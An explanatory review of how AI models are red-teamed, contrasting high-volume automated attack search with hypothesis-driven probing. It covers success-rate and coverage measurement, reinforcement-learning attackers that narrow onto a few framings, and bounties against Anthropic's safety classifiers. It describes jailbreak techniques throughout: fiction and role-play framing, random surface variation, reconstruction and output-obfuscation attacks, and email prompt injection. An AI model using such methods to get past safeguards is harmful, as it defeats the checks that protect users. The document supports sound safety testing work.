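# Brute-force and reasoning-driven red teaming of AI models: what each misses

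## What are brute-force and reasoning-driven red teaming, and what does coverage mean?

Red teaming is the practice of attacking or probing an AI system to find its failures before others do. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, counts both "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors" and risks from misuse among those failures. The term is older than AI, and CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, explains it with the example of a bank that hires a team to break into its own vault. A successful break-in reveals a weakness, and a failed one gives some evidence of security, but how much evidence depends on what the team tried. A team that uses only lockpicks and rope doesn't test whether someone could persuade an employee to open the door.

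Testers of AI models choose what to try in two broad ways. In brute-force red teaming, they produce and score a very large number of attacks, with little or no theory of why any of them should work. A tester might have a program write half a million questions, then look only at the ones that drew a bad answer. In reasoning-driven red teaming, testers form a hypothesis about how the system works, test it, and use the result to choose the next probe. A tester who suspects that a model reacts to alarming words more than to harmful purposes might send two requests with the same purpose, only one of which uses alarming words, and choose the next request based on the answers.

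### The parts of a test

Suppose a company lets a language model read and send its employees' email, an example that CSET also uses. The *target* is what the testers attack, either the model alone or the model with its safeguards. In this example, it is the email assistant and any filters around it. The *threat model* is the stated list of harms, attackers and settings that the test should cover. One entry might be a prompt injection attack, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email and the assistant obeys them and sends out company data. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the threat model as three components: a criterion for success, a probability distribution over the goals that attackers pursue, and the conditions they work under, such as their resources and information.

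A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. For instance, a model might refuse a direct request for insults but write them as lines for a character in a play. A *universal jailbreak* is a template that works, with small changes, on many forbidden requests.

Developers often defend against such attacks with a *safety classifier*, a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) has two, one for the user's messages and one for the model's answers. Human testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking a newer version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), and none found a universal jailbreak that drew highly detailed answers to every forbidden question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

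The *scorer* is the program, model or person that decides whether an attack succeeded and how badly. For the email assistant, a short program could check whether a message containing the protected data left the outbox. From the scorer's verdicts comes the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts on which the target produced the forbidden result. If 30 of 200 attempts work, the rate is 15%. In the notation of Lin, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Against The Achilles’ Heel*, slightly simplified,

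ASR = (1/n) Σ I(Qᵢ),

where n is the number of attacking queries and I(Qᵢ) equals 1 if the model complied with query Qᵢ and 0 if it did not.

Two choices in the formula can change the result a great deal. The first is the denominator. Some studies divide by the number of attempts, while others divide by the number of test goals and count a goal as reached if any of several attempts worked. If each attempt on a target has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, so the same target can have a success rate of 10% or 65% depending on the denominator.

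The other choice is the scorer. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight scorers on the same answers from two Llama models under one automated attack. The success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. A human annotator found little difference between the models (4.2% for Llama 2, 5.0% for Llama 3), yet one scorer gave Llama 2 more than twice the rate of Llama 3, and another did the reverse. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and each measures its quantity well. They think many published comparisons fail to meet one of these conditions.

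### Two studies from 2022

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one model write the tests for another. They generated 500,000 opening questions and put them to a 280-billion-parameter chatbot. A trained classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive. Until then, people had mostly written such tests by hand, and the machine-written ones turned up different material. Of the 100 phrases most strongly associated with offensive replies, 37 did not occur in an earlier dataset of human-written attacks.

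Later that year, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reported on 324 crowdworkers whom Anthropic paid to make its chatbots misbehave in open conversation. The workers produced 38,961 attacks, about 80% of them from roughly 50 people. Reviewers who reread a sample showed only poor to fair agreement on which attacks had succeeded. In their own informal testing, the researchers also found a successful class of attack, based on role-play, that the dataset lacked. Both studies predate ChatGPT, and their success rates describe the chatbots of that time.

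### How attacks are chosen, and who chooses them

Two separate distinctions matter in comparing these studies: whether testers choose attacks by volume or by hypothesis, and whether a person or a machine chooses them. Reading the studies as machine volume against human insight confuses the two. Ordinary usage does too. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes red teaming as the work of "dedicated individuals or teams", while many researchers use "automated" as if it meant "without thinking".

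People can red team by brute force. Some crowdworkers in the study by Ganguli and colleagues repeatedly filled one sentence template with different words, because the pay rewarded finished tasks. The researchers' role-play attacks instead started from the idea that the model's trained helpfulness could work against its trained harmlessness.

Both brute-force and reasoning-driven red teaming can also be automated. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tests two Anthropic models with four families of automated attack, run over 7,826 harmful requests. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, instead uses AI agents to investigate a model's behavior, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s AI safety tool Petri uses autonomous agents to study model behavior* (2025).

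| | A person chooses the attacks | A machine chooses the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **By volume** | Crowdworkers in the study by Ganguli and colleagues refill one template; a programmer writes a script that tries every entry on a long list | The question-writing model of Perez and colleagues samples 500,000 tests |
| **By hypothesis** | Researchers suspect that helpfulness can override harmlessness and test the idea with role-play; a programmer writes a script that varies one feature to check a guess | A reasoning model reads a refusal, proposes an explanation and designs the next probe; AI agents audit a model with Petri |

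People who write scripts appear in both rows because a script only carries out a choice that somebody has already made. They also switch between scripted and manual work. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) covers users' attempts at a set of AI security challenges, and users had both scripted and manual sessions in 187 of the 347 cases that involved any automation.

Feedback alone does not turn brute force into reasoning. Perez and colleagues also trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, which raised the probability of whatever had scored well. That attacker adapted constantly but had no hypothesis that a result could contradict. Other methods are harder to classify. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes a system for testing AI agents against prompt injection. A language model first writes one attempt for each of 132 cataloged sub-techniques, which is a brute-force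 sweep. It then revises the failed attempts using a second model's comments, which is at least close to reasoning.

### Failure regions and coverage

Counting successful attacks is a poor way to count weaknesses, because one weakness can produce thousands of successes. Software testers met this problem first. Inputs that make a program fail tend to cluster, and *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs* (2020) calls each cluster a failure region, which has a size and a shape. If a program takes two numbers, its failure regions can be drawn on a square as blocks, strips or scattered points.

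For AI models, it makes more sense to define a failure region by its cause, since sentences are not points on a square. Here, a *failure region* is a set of related inputs or conversations that make the target fail for the same underlying reason. Causes are hard to observe, and *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* (2023) notes that even in ordinary software, one fault can produce several clusters of failing inputs and several faults can share one cluster. Damianakis and Psounis picture one region per attack technique and call defining these regions an open problem. In practice, testers count attack families, which are groups of attacks that share one strategy, and hope that these families correspond reasonably well to failure regions.

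*Coverage* is the share of a target's failure regions that testing has reached. It can differ greatly from the success rate, as an invented example shows. A customer-service assistant must never reveal one customer's records to another, but it has three unrelated weaknesses: it reveals them when the request is framed as fiction (region A), when the request is in a language that its safety training barely included (region B), and when a user spreads the request over a long conversation (region C). Two testers make 1,000 attempts each.

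| | Successes with fiction (A) | Successes with the rare language (B) | Successes with long conversations (C) | Attack success rate | Coverage by number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester 1 | 900 of 1,000 | no attempts | no attempts | 90% | 1 of 3 |
| Tester 2 | 240 of 400 | 30 of 300 | 30 of 300 | 30% | 3 of 3 |

Tester 1 found fiction early and kept varying it. Suppose the developer repairs region A completely. Tester 1's success rate drops from 90% to zero and the assistant looks safe, although regions B and C are as vulnerable as before.

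Coverage can also be weighted by how likely people are to encounter each region in use. If 60% of the failures customers would encounter came from region A, 10% from B and 30% from C, Tester 1's coverage would be 60% by likelihood but still one in three by number. The weighted figure is more useful for accidents, but it is less reassuring against a determined attacker, who needs only one open region.

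Real searches behave like Tester 1. Perez and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attacker drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, about eleven times the rate of the original questions, but 78% of its questions contained the same word. Damianakis and Psounis report that in *ASPIRE* (2026), a red-teaming system for AI agents, a search that only refined known successes beat one that only explored, by 45.5% to 40.0%, but found 24 distinct vulnerabilities compared with 81.

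Leaving out classes of attack can make a target look safer than it is, but never less safe. Let R_c be the target's survival rate against the best available attack from class c. A test that covers only a set S of classes measures the minimum of R_c over S, which can never be lower than the minimum over all classes. In an example from Damianakis and Psounis, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash survived a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios at 150 attempts per scenario. It survived in only 36% when the testers confined the attacker to a single technique.

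Published coverage figures depend on the unit being counted. Damianakis and Psounis found a working attack against the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B in all six classes of their catalog and for more than 90% of its 34 techniques, so their coverage is 100% by class but somewhat lower by technique. *ASPIRE* counts combinations of consequence, method and environment. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) divides behavior into a grid of 625 cells and reports the share that a search has filled, but a filled cell does not necessarily contain a serious failure.

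All three measures divide by the number of items on a list that researchers drew up, not by the number of failure regions in the target. Nobody knows that second number, though statistical methods can estimate it under certain assumptions. A low score may mean that the search was weak or that the target was strong.

### Three gaps

Red teaming misses failures for different reasons, which need different remedies. A test log can't be used to tell these reasons apart, because it has no entries for the failures that were missed.

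The search could reach some regions but hasn't yet. If a generator produces an input from a region once in 100,000 samples, a run of 10,000 samples misses that region about 90% of the time, and a run of 500,000 misses it less than 1% of the time. More attempts and a more varied generator both help. Perez and colleagues said they generated hundreds of thousands of questions partly because their generator had inherited biases from its training data and would otherwise miss some topics.

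Other regions contain attacks that the search cannot produce, however large its budget. The same generator cut its text off after the first question mark, so it could not find a failure that develops over several turns. Perez and colleagues had to build a separate test with whole dialogues, in which offensive replies tended to become more frequent as adversarial conversations went on. Damianakis and Psounis use one sub-technique per attack, so their current search cannot find a weakness that appears only when techniques are combined. The median attack template in curated collections combines three techniques. A group of people can have similar limits. Ganguli and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks, none of which tried to misuse the models' ability to write code. They thought that domain experts might have supplied such attacks.

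The remaining gap consists of harms that nobody listed. An attack may cause such a harm during the test and go uncounted. Wan and colleagues examined a widely used scorer that had no category for misinformation, and 23 of the 35 successes it missed were answers to misinformation requests. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* and wrote, "Risk coverage is a design decision rather than a discovery."

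## How does high-volume attack search work, and what does it miss?

High-volume methods run the same basic loop. A generator writes a batch of attacks, a program sends them to the target model, and a scorer rates each answer. The program then varies the best-scoring attacks to make the next batch. The loop can run thousands of times before a person reads any of the results.

The methods differ mainly in how they use the score. Random variation uses it only to determine when to stop. Score-guided search uses it to select which attack to change next. Reinforcement learning uses it to train the attacker model to write more attacks like those that scored well.

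### Random variation and the number of attempts

The simplest version of the loop takes a forbidden request, makes small random changes to its surface, such as its capitalization, and sends it again until an answer counts as harmful or the budget runs out. A failed attempt doesn't influence the next one. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tried this on 159 forbidden requests, with up to 10,000 attempts at each. They got harmful answers to 89% of the requests from GPT-4o and 78% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though newer models have since overtaken both. Asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet once, without any changes, had worked for fewer than 1% of the requests.

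Success rose smoothly with the number of attempts, N, and roughly followed a power law:

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b),

where ASR is the share of requests reached at least once, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000, which implies a b of about 0.28. Each tenfold increase in attempts then cuts −log(ASR) roughly in half, so the same curve would pass through about 62% at 1,000 attempts and 88% at 100,000. When Hughes and colleagues fitted curves to only the first 1,000 text attempts, their forecasts for 10,000 were off by 4.4 percentage points on average.

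The curve is gradual because some requests are much harder than others. If request i has a chance pᵢ of success on each attempt, then

ASR(N) = 1 − average of (1 − pᵢ)^N.

A request with a 10% chance of succeeding per attempt almost always succeeds within a few dozen attempts. One with a 0.01% chance per attempt has a 37% chance of failing all 10,000 times. The easy requests succeed first, so progress slows as the remaining ones get harder.

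Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that this produces a true power law. Based on tests of open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, he argues that the exponent drifts upward as attempts accumulate. If so, a forecast with a fixed exponent will underestimate how often a persistent attacker succeeds. The 2024 forecasts were indeed too low for the models on which the attack eventually succeeded most.

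The curve measures success but not coverage, because every attempt uses the same kind of attack. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a hundred attempts with surface changes achieved 3% of test goals on a defended Llama model, while a hundred attempts with a different type of disguise achieved 67%. A tester who tried only surface changes, however many times, could easily have concluded that the defense worked.

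### Why optimizing for success narrows the search

Score-guided search uses its budget more efficiently. Some programs rank their attempts and modify the best ones. Others use an attacker model that reads the target's refusal and rewrites the request. Both methods build new attempts from near misses, so the attempts cluster around whatever worked early.

Reinforcement learning takes this further. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, give the usual objective, which in simplified notation is to maximize

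E[r(x, y)] − λD(π, π₀).

Here x is an attack, y is the target's answer, and r is the score. D measures how far the trained attacker π has moved from the original model π₀, and λ sets the size of the penalty for that distance. The penalty keeps the attacker from drifting too far from its original way of writing, but the formula doesn't reward finding a second way to succeed.

An attacker that favors its most successful methods can quickly almost stop trying others that still work. In a hypothetical example, an attacker splits its attempts equally between two attack families, which succeed 30% and 20% of the time. After each round, it multiplies each family's share of attempts by that family's success rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%. After ten rounds, 98% of its attempts go to the better family, even though the other still works 20% of the time.

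Real training is messier, but researchers at Microsoft have seen much the same thing. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained attacker models with a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO, in some runs alongside a defender that was also learning. Their best attacker succeeded on about 90% of test goals against GPT-4.1, but the attacks tended to narrow to a few framings over training. Two existing remedies that act on the attacker's choice of individual words didn't solve the problem. One slightly improved diversity but was hard to tune. The other kept word choice varied but left the dominant strategy unchanged, which makes sense because a model can tell the same cover story in many different words. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a fix would have to reward new strategies.

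They also suspect that the narrowing hurt the defender. It did well on some benchmarks but worse against a collection of jailbreaks unlike those it had trained on.

### An experiment on lost diversity

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) set out to reproduce and measure the collapse. The attacker was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the defender was Phi-4-mini, a smaller model. In each of 12 rounds, the attacker trained twice and the defender once. Each time it trained, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 goals, and each attack earned 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it didn't. The three runs produced 110,592 training attacks in all.

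GRPO compares each attack with the others written for the same goal:

A = (r − r̄)/σ,

where r is the attack's reward and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group. If one attack out of 16 succeeds, its A is a little under 4 and each failure gets about −0.25, so training pushes the attacker strongly toward the one that worked. If all 16 fail, every A is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that goal.

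To measure diversity, Tava had each version of the attacker write eight attacks on each of 26 other goals. A language model converted every attack into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The measure, *attack diversity retention*, is the average distance between attacks on the same goal, divided by the same average for the untrained attacker. Before training began, Tava decided to call diversity reduced if the measure and its whole 95% confidence interval fell below 0.75 while the attacker remained effective. All three runs met these conditions at round 12.

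| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity retained | 63% | 61% | 63% |
| Diversity retained, comparing attacks of similar length | 71% | 68% | 72% |
| Goals reached on the first attempt, before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Goals reached on the first attempt, after training | 85% | 58% | 77% |
| Share of successful training attacks that used hypothetical or fictional framing, at the last update | 79% | 63% | 32% |

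By the last update, the attackers could reach all 26 goals within eight attempts, but their attacks were also at their least varied. Anyone watching only the success rate would have missed this and thought the red teaming was at its best.

The drop may be smaller than it appears. Attacks grew longer during training, and longer texts tend to lie closer together by this measure. Comparing attacks of similar length shrinks the drop to around 30%, with confidence intervals that reach past the threshold. Tava also decided to stop after seeing that the intervals had fallen below 0.75, which favors a positive result. Every run also trained a defender, so the experiment can't show whether the attacker would have narrowed as much against a fixed target.

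Run 3, in the last row of the table, lost as much diversity as Run 1, yet its successes were spread over four attack families. The diversity score measures the distance between texts, while coverage depends on the number of families. Across all runs, the leading family changed during training, but its share of successes barely changed. Changing the format of the request accounted for 65% of the untrained attacker's 20 successes, and hypothetical framing accounted for 63% of the 5,616 successes late in training.

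In two of the runs, diversity rose to 1.4 and 1.7 times its starting level before it fell, so a short test would have suggested that training made the attacks more varied.

### Keeping the best attack of every kind

One response to narrowing is to make variety part of the goal. Quality-diversity search, a family of methods from evolutionary computing, looks for the best example of each of many kinds. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, brought it to the red teaming of language models. They drew up a grid with ten harm categories along one side and ten attack styles along the other, and each of the 100 cells holds one attack. After filling the grid with starting attacks, the search repeats these steps:

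1. The program picks an attack from the grid and chooses a different cell for its offspring, with a preference for cells whose current attack is weak.
2. A language model rewrites the attack to fit the new cell's harm category and style.
3. The program throws the new attack away if its wording is too close to the original.
4. The target answers, and a judge model compares this answer with the one that the cell's current attack produced.
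5. Whichever attack drew the more harmful answer keeps the cell.

An attack on one subject often works on another after small changes, so the search can adapt attacks from filled cells to fill others. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the attacks in the grid worked against two Llama models, and a version of the search that wrote each attack from scratch did worse.

Removing the filter in step 3 raised success from 92% to 99%, but it also nearly doubled the overlap in wording between attacks, from 0.42 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the search copied its strongest attacks into many cells. The categories overlap, so the same request can count as both fraud and cybercrime, or as both role-play and an appeal to authority. A full grid with a hundred labels can therefore contain only a few failure regions.

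Wang and colleagues combined the grid with reinforcement learning. They trained several attackers, rewarding them for producing attacks that fit assigned cells, and filled 28% more cells than earlier methods. This addresses narrowing within the grid, but people still have to decide what the grid contains.

### What a grid leaves out

*Manifold of Failure* sorts prompts into 625 cells by how indirectly the request is phrased and how much authority the writer claims. The search started from 100 seed prompts and sent 15,000 queries to each of three models. On Llama 3 8B, it filled 63% of the cells, and 370 cells held an attack that scored above 0.5 for harm on a scale from 0 to 1. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, it filled only 36%, and 146 cells held an attack that scored above 0.5.

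Filling more of the grid did not mean finding more failures. On GPT-5-Mini, the search filled 72% of the cells, more than on any other model, but none scored above 0.5. On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR, a method in which an attacker model keeps refining a single request, filled 63% of the cells but found 73 high-scoring ones, half as many as the grid search.

In *Manifold of Failure*, four different searches against GPT-5-Mini, including random sampling, all peaked at a score of exactly 0.50. The paper presents this result as strong robustness. That may be right, but the identical peaks could just as easily come from the scoring, which gave equal weight to the judges' votes and their stated confidence.

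Using only two axes also loses information. Suppose one request works because it is in a rare language and another, in English, works for an unrelated reason, but both are equally indirect and claim equal authority. They land in the same cell, and the search deletes the one with the lower score, so the map shows one weakness where the search found two. More axes would help, but each one multiplies the number of cells. A third axis with 25 steps would turn 625 cells into 15,625.

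In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) tested whether categories could emerge during the search. They replaced the fixed grid with groups, or "species," that form as attacks come in. They tried two similarity measures and two grouping methods, plus a version with no groups. They ran each of the five setups ten times against Llama 3.1 8B, with 2,000 attempts per run.

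In every setup, the 50 best attacks became more alike as the search went on. The number of species didn't predict much. One setup typically ended with 89 species and another with only two, yet the one with two tied for the highest scores. (The differences in score between grouping methods were too uncertain to rank them.)

The setup with two species also shows how automatic grouping can go wrong. It links attacks in chains, so if A resembles B and B resembles C, all three are grouped together even when A and C have nothing in common. In an earlier test on 3,139 stored prompts, about 81% of the prompts this method grouped were in a species dominated by a topic other than their own. With a different similarity measure, the figure was under 2%. When a program finds the categories, human judgment still shapes them through the choice of similarity measure, where it is harder to see.

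### Adaptive and static attacks on recent models

Much of this work uses small open-weight models. Nicola Franco tested much stronger models in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. The paper first appeared in June 2026 with results for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a later version added Fable 5.1. Franco used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories.

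Two of the four attack families are adaptive. In tree search, an attacker model develops several versions of a request at once and drops the weak ones. In iterative refinement, the attacker model repeatedly rewrites a request in response to refusals. One-shot persuasion rewrites the request once, for example as an appeal to authority, without feedback from the target. Static disguises apply a fixed transformation, such as an encoding or a stock role-play template. A scorer flagged apparent successes during the attacks, and a panel of five models from different companies then reviewed them. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of the five judged the answer harmful.

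| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Iterative refinement | 7.66% (partial run) | 4.70% (partial run) | not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Static disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

The static disguises produced 80 confirmed successes against Opus 4.8 and 17 against Fable 5, in 46,956 attempts on each. These success rates aren't strictly comparable with those for tree search, because one tree-search attempt is a whole series of messages, while a static attempt is one disguise of one request. But the gap remains when successes are counted by request. Each request had six disguises, so even if all 80 successes against Opus 4.8 involved different requests, the disguises worked on only about 1% of them, compared with 8.5% for tree search. A large test built from old templates would have made these two models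 look much safer than they are.

Against Fable 5.1, a single persuasive rewrite with no feedback did nearly as well as a full tree search, so the results don't fit a simple contrast between adaptive and static attacks. Franco used a newer attacker model on Fable 5.1, which may explain some of the increase in attack success over Fable 5.

Fable 5's advantage under tree search also came partly from returning no answer to many attempts. It answered only 56% of the tree-search and persuasion attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among the tree-search attempts that got an answer, the attack success rates were almost identical, at 9.7% and 10.1%. Under persuasion, the difference between the models remained.

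About half of tree search's successes against the two Fable models came at the first step. Franco takes this as a sign that further searching brings diminishing returns, which is true for this kind of search. But the searches ran for only a few steps and all started from the same list of requests, so they provide little evidence about weaknesses that take longer to reach.

### Blind spots built into the loop

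Some failures are hard for the loop to find however long it runs. The most direct cause is a scorer that can't recognize them. If the target gives a harmful answer and the scorer rates it harmless, the loop counts the attack as unsuccessful and steers later attempts away from that region. *Manifold of Failure* tested this by replacing its usual scorer, which has ten harm categories, with one for toxic language. The number of high-scoring cells fell from 370 to 288 on Llama 3 8B and from 146 to 103 on GPT-OSS-20B. The toxicity scorer had trouble detecting harm in a neutral tone, such as misinformation and privacy violations.

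Franco's five judges checked only what the first scorer had flagged, so they could remove false alarms but not recover missed successes, and the published rates are lower bounds. Franco also read a sample of confirmed successes and found that roughly a fifth opened with a refusal or an educational framing before supplying what the attacker wanted. A scorer that gives too much weight to the first sentence would miss these. Scorers can also overcount successes. In a cybersecurity test by Samvelyan and colleagues, the automated scorer counted every attack in the grid as a success, while human experts accepted between 80% and 94%.

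Guided search also needs partial success to build on. Suppose an assistant leaks data only when a message contains one particular product code. Every message without the code scores zero, even if it is one character off, so the scores can't guide the search. Reinforcement learning has the same problem, since the attacker learns nothing from a group of 16 attempts that all fail. At the start of Tava's runs, about 61% of the groups provided no learning signal, even though the defender was a small model with ordinary weaknesses. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave their attacker a second reward for writing prompts that a judge model considered coherent and faithful to the assigned strategy. This provides a signal early on, but it favors prompts that are recognizable as attacks. When a failure has no near misses, guided search does no better than random sampling, and success depends on how rare the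 failure is.

Long conversations are hard to search because the number of possibilities multiplies with each turn. With ten sensible messages to choose from at each turn, there are 100,000 possible five-turn conversations and 10²⁰ twenty-turn ones. Best-of-N, Tava's experiment and *Manifold of Failure* all avoid the problem by testing single messages. Bullwinkel and colleagues allowed up to five turns, and their larger attacker's success on one benchmark rose from 79.5% with a single message to 91%. But their main reward scores each reply separately, so an opening message that sets up a later failure gets little reward if the immediate reply is harmless. The second reward partly compensates by judging whether the whole series of messages escalates sensibly, though this again favors escalation that the judge model recognizes.

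Finally, the search is limited by its seeds, because variation usually changes the form of a request but not what is requested. By design, all 10,000 Best-of-N attempts carry the same request. Evolutionary search can change the request more, but its attacks often stay close to the seeds. Shelar and Desell started every run from the same 50 prompts. In the highest score band, one of their setups had 70 attacks that belonged to no species, and 34 of those came from a single seed about attacking databases.

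## How does hypothesis-driven probing work, and what does it miss?

Hypothesis-driven probing relies on knowledge about the target, including what its refusals and odd answers suggest. For example, if a model leaks information only when a prompt contains one exact product code, scores can't guide a search toward that code, but a tester who has read the developer's documentation might try it within the hour.

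Weissman (1995), in *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems*, describes the same procedure in computer security testing, where it dates from the early 1970s and is called the Flaw Hypothesis Methodology. Testers list suspected flaws, confirm or reject each one, look for the general weakness behind the confirmed ones, and recommend repairs. A computer security course at UC Davis (2025) still teaches nearly the same steps. Much of the method's value comes from generalizing. In one test of an IBM operating system, a simple coding error led testers to faulty library code, and then to the same error elsewhere in the system.

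Weissman's testers confirmed most of their guesses on paper, by reading design documents and code. Nobody can read a language model that way, so testers of AI have to check most guesses by querying the target, which may answer the same query differently each time. Their version of the cycle looks like this:

1. Notice something odd, such as a refusal that makes no sense.
2. Propose at least two possible causes.
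3. Design a probe for which those causes predict different results.
4. Work out where else the surviving cause should produce failures.
5. Check that prediction on cases that played no part in forming the guess.

### Telling two causes apart

Suppose a hardware store's assistant refuses to explain how to kill the moss on a lawn. The topic could be the cause, if the developer trained the assistant to avoid garden chemicals. The phrasing could also be the cause, if the assistant reacts to the word "kill." Asking about moss in fifty more ways, always with the same verb, would only produce more refusals, which both explanations predict. The tester instead varies the topic and the verb separately and asks 20 questions of each type, with these invented results:

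| | Questions that say "kill" | Questions with a neutral verb |
|---|---|---|
| **Removing moss** | 17 refusals out of 20 | 1 refusal out of 20 |
| **Closing a frozen computer program** | 16 refusals out of 20 | no refusals out of 20 |

The refusals fill the left column, so the verb is the likely cause. They would fill the top row if the topic were the cause, and only the top left cell if the assistant reacted only to the topic and the verb together.

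A probe is informative to the extent that the rival predictions differ. In the odds form of Bayes' rule,

odds after = odds before × P(result | phrasing) / P(result | topic).

Suppose the tester thinks phrasing and topic are equally likely causes, and expects the assistant to refuse 10% of neutrally worded moss questions if the cause is phrasing and 80% if it is the topic. Each answered question then multiplies the odds in favor of phrasing by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, so three different questions, all answered, bring the odds to about 91 to 1. More moss questions with "kill" in them would be refused at the same rate under either cause, so even a hundred of them would leave the odds unchanged.

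Next, the tester generalizes the guess. If the assistant reacts to violent verbs of any kind, it should also refuse to explain how to shoot a portrait or execute a command. If it refuses the question about the portrait but answers the one about the command, the guess was too broad. The tester then needs a narrower guess and new verbs to test it on, since the revised guess will already fit the cases that prompted the revision. Translating the questions would help show whether the assistant reacts to the English word or to its meaning.

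Microsoft's AI red team uses similar comparisons. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) describes a model that accepted text and images. It usually refused text requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the instructions were inside an image. This pointed to a gap in its safety training for images. To test for gender bias, the team asked an image generator for scenes with people such as a secretary and a boss, without mentioning gender, and ran each prompt 50 times. Repetition matters because the outputs vary. Even 50 acceptable results in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%, at 95% confidence.

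Researchers have applied the same cycle to safety training as a whole. *Jailbroken* (2023) proposes two reasons why safety training fails: a model's training goals can conflict, and safety training covers fewer kinds of input than general training does. The researchers then used both ideas to construct new attacks, which is a harder test than explaining old ones. Still, a working attack doesn't prove the explanation behind it, because a different explanation might have predicted the same success. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the reasons for such failures as insufficiently understood, and adds a third reason, a general lack of robustness.

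### Thousands of hours against safety classifiers

Anthropic has published detailed results of several large exercises in which people attacked the classifiers that guard its models against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 bounty for which 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405. About 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. They worked for an estimated 4,720 hours, based on usage logs, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, which is why the figure usually given is "over 3,000 hours." The testers knew how the system was built and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions.

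The testers submitted 113 reports. None contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's, though nine contained answers to more than six at that level. When answers had to be about as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report covered more than five questions, and no tester covered more than six across all their reports. This robustness came with a refusal rate of about 44% on ordinary traffic, far too high for a usable product.

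In the most successful reports, testers mostly exploited the grading system rather than defeating the classifiers. They reworded questions until they were nearly harmless, or drew out very long answers that happened to mention many items on the scoring sheet. Sharma and colleagues concluded that attackers target the weakest component, which here seemed to be the evaluation. One report also revealed an ordinary software bug that let a little more text through after a classifier had flagged an answer.

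In February 2025 Anthropic opened a public demo with eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two and shared $55,000 in prizes. HackerOne, which helped run the contest, reports in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that one winner used a universal jailbreak, one used a borderline case, and two used several separate jailbreaks.

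Anthropic reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours, but these figures cover only people who passed at least one question. A total of 13,960 people tried the demo, so the winners were 1.2% of the reported participants, or 0.03% of everyone who tried it. The demo also made attacks easier, because a grader told people at once whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would struggle to judge, and because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

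The bounty produced no universal jailbreak and the demo produced one, after broadly similar amounts of work. Differences in the exercises' questions and feedback may explain this, but so could chance alone. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate, finding none in 3,000 hours is compatible with a true rate of up to about one per 1,000 hours, at 95% confidence.

### A weakness between two checks

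*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two types of attack found in further testing of the two-classifier design. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters a harmful request in harmless-looking pieces, and the model puts them together. In an output obfuscation attack, the model answers in disguised terms that can look innocent to anyone who hasn't read the question. Anthropic concluded that both attacks worked partly because one classifier checked the question and the other checked the answer, while the harm was apparent only from the two together.

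The shared cause of these attacks suggested a change in structure, a single "exchange classifier" that checks the answer alongside the question while the model is still writing. A developer who looked at the attacks one at a time might have blocked each disguise separately. Weissman had recommended looking for flaws where components meet, because organizations assign people to components and often leave nobody responsible for how the components fit together.

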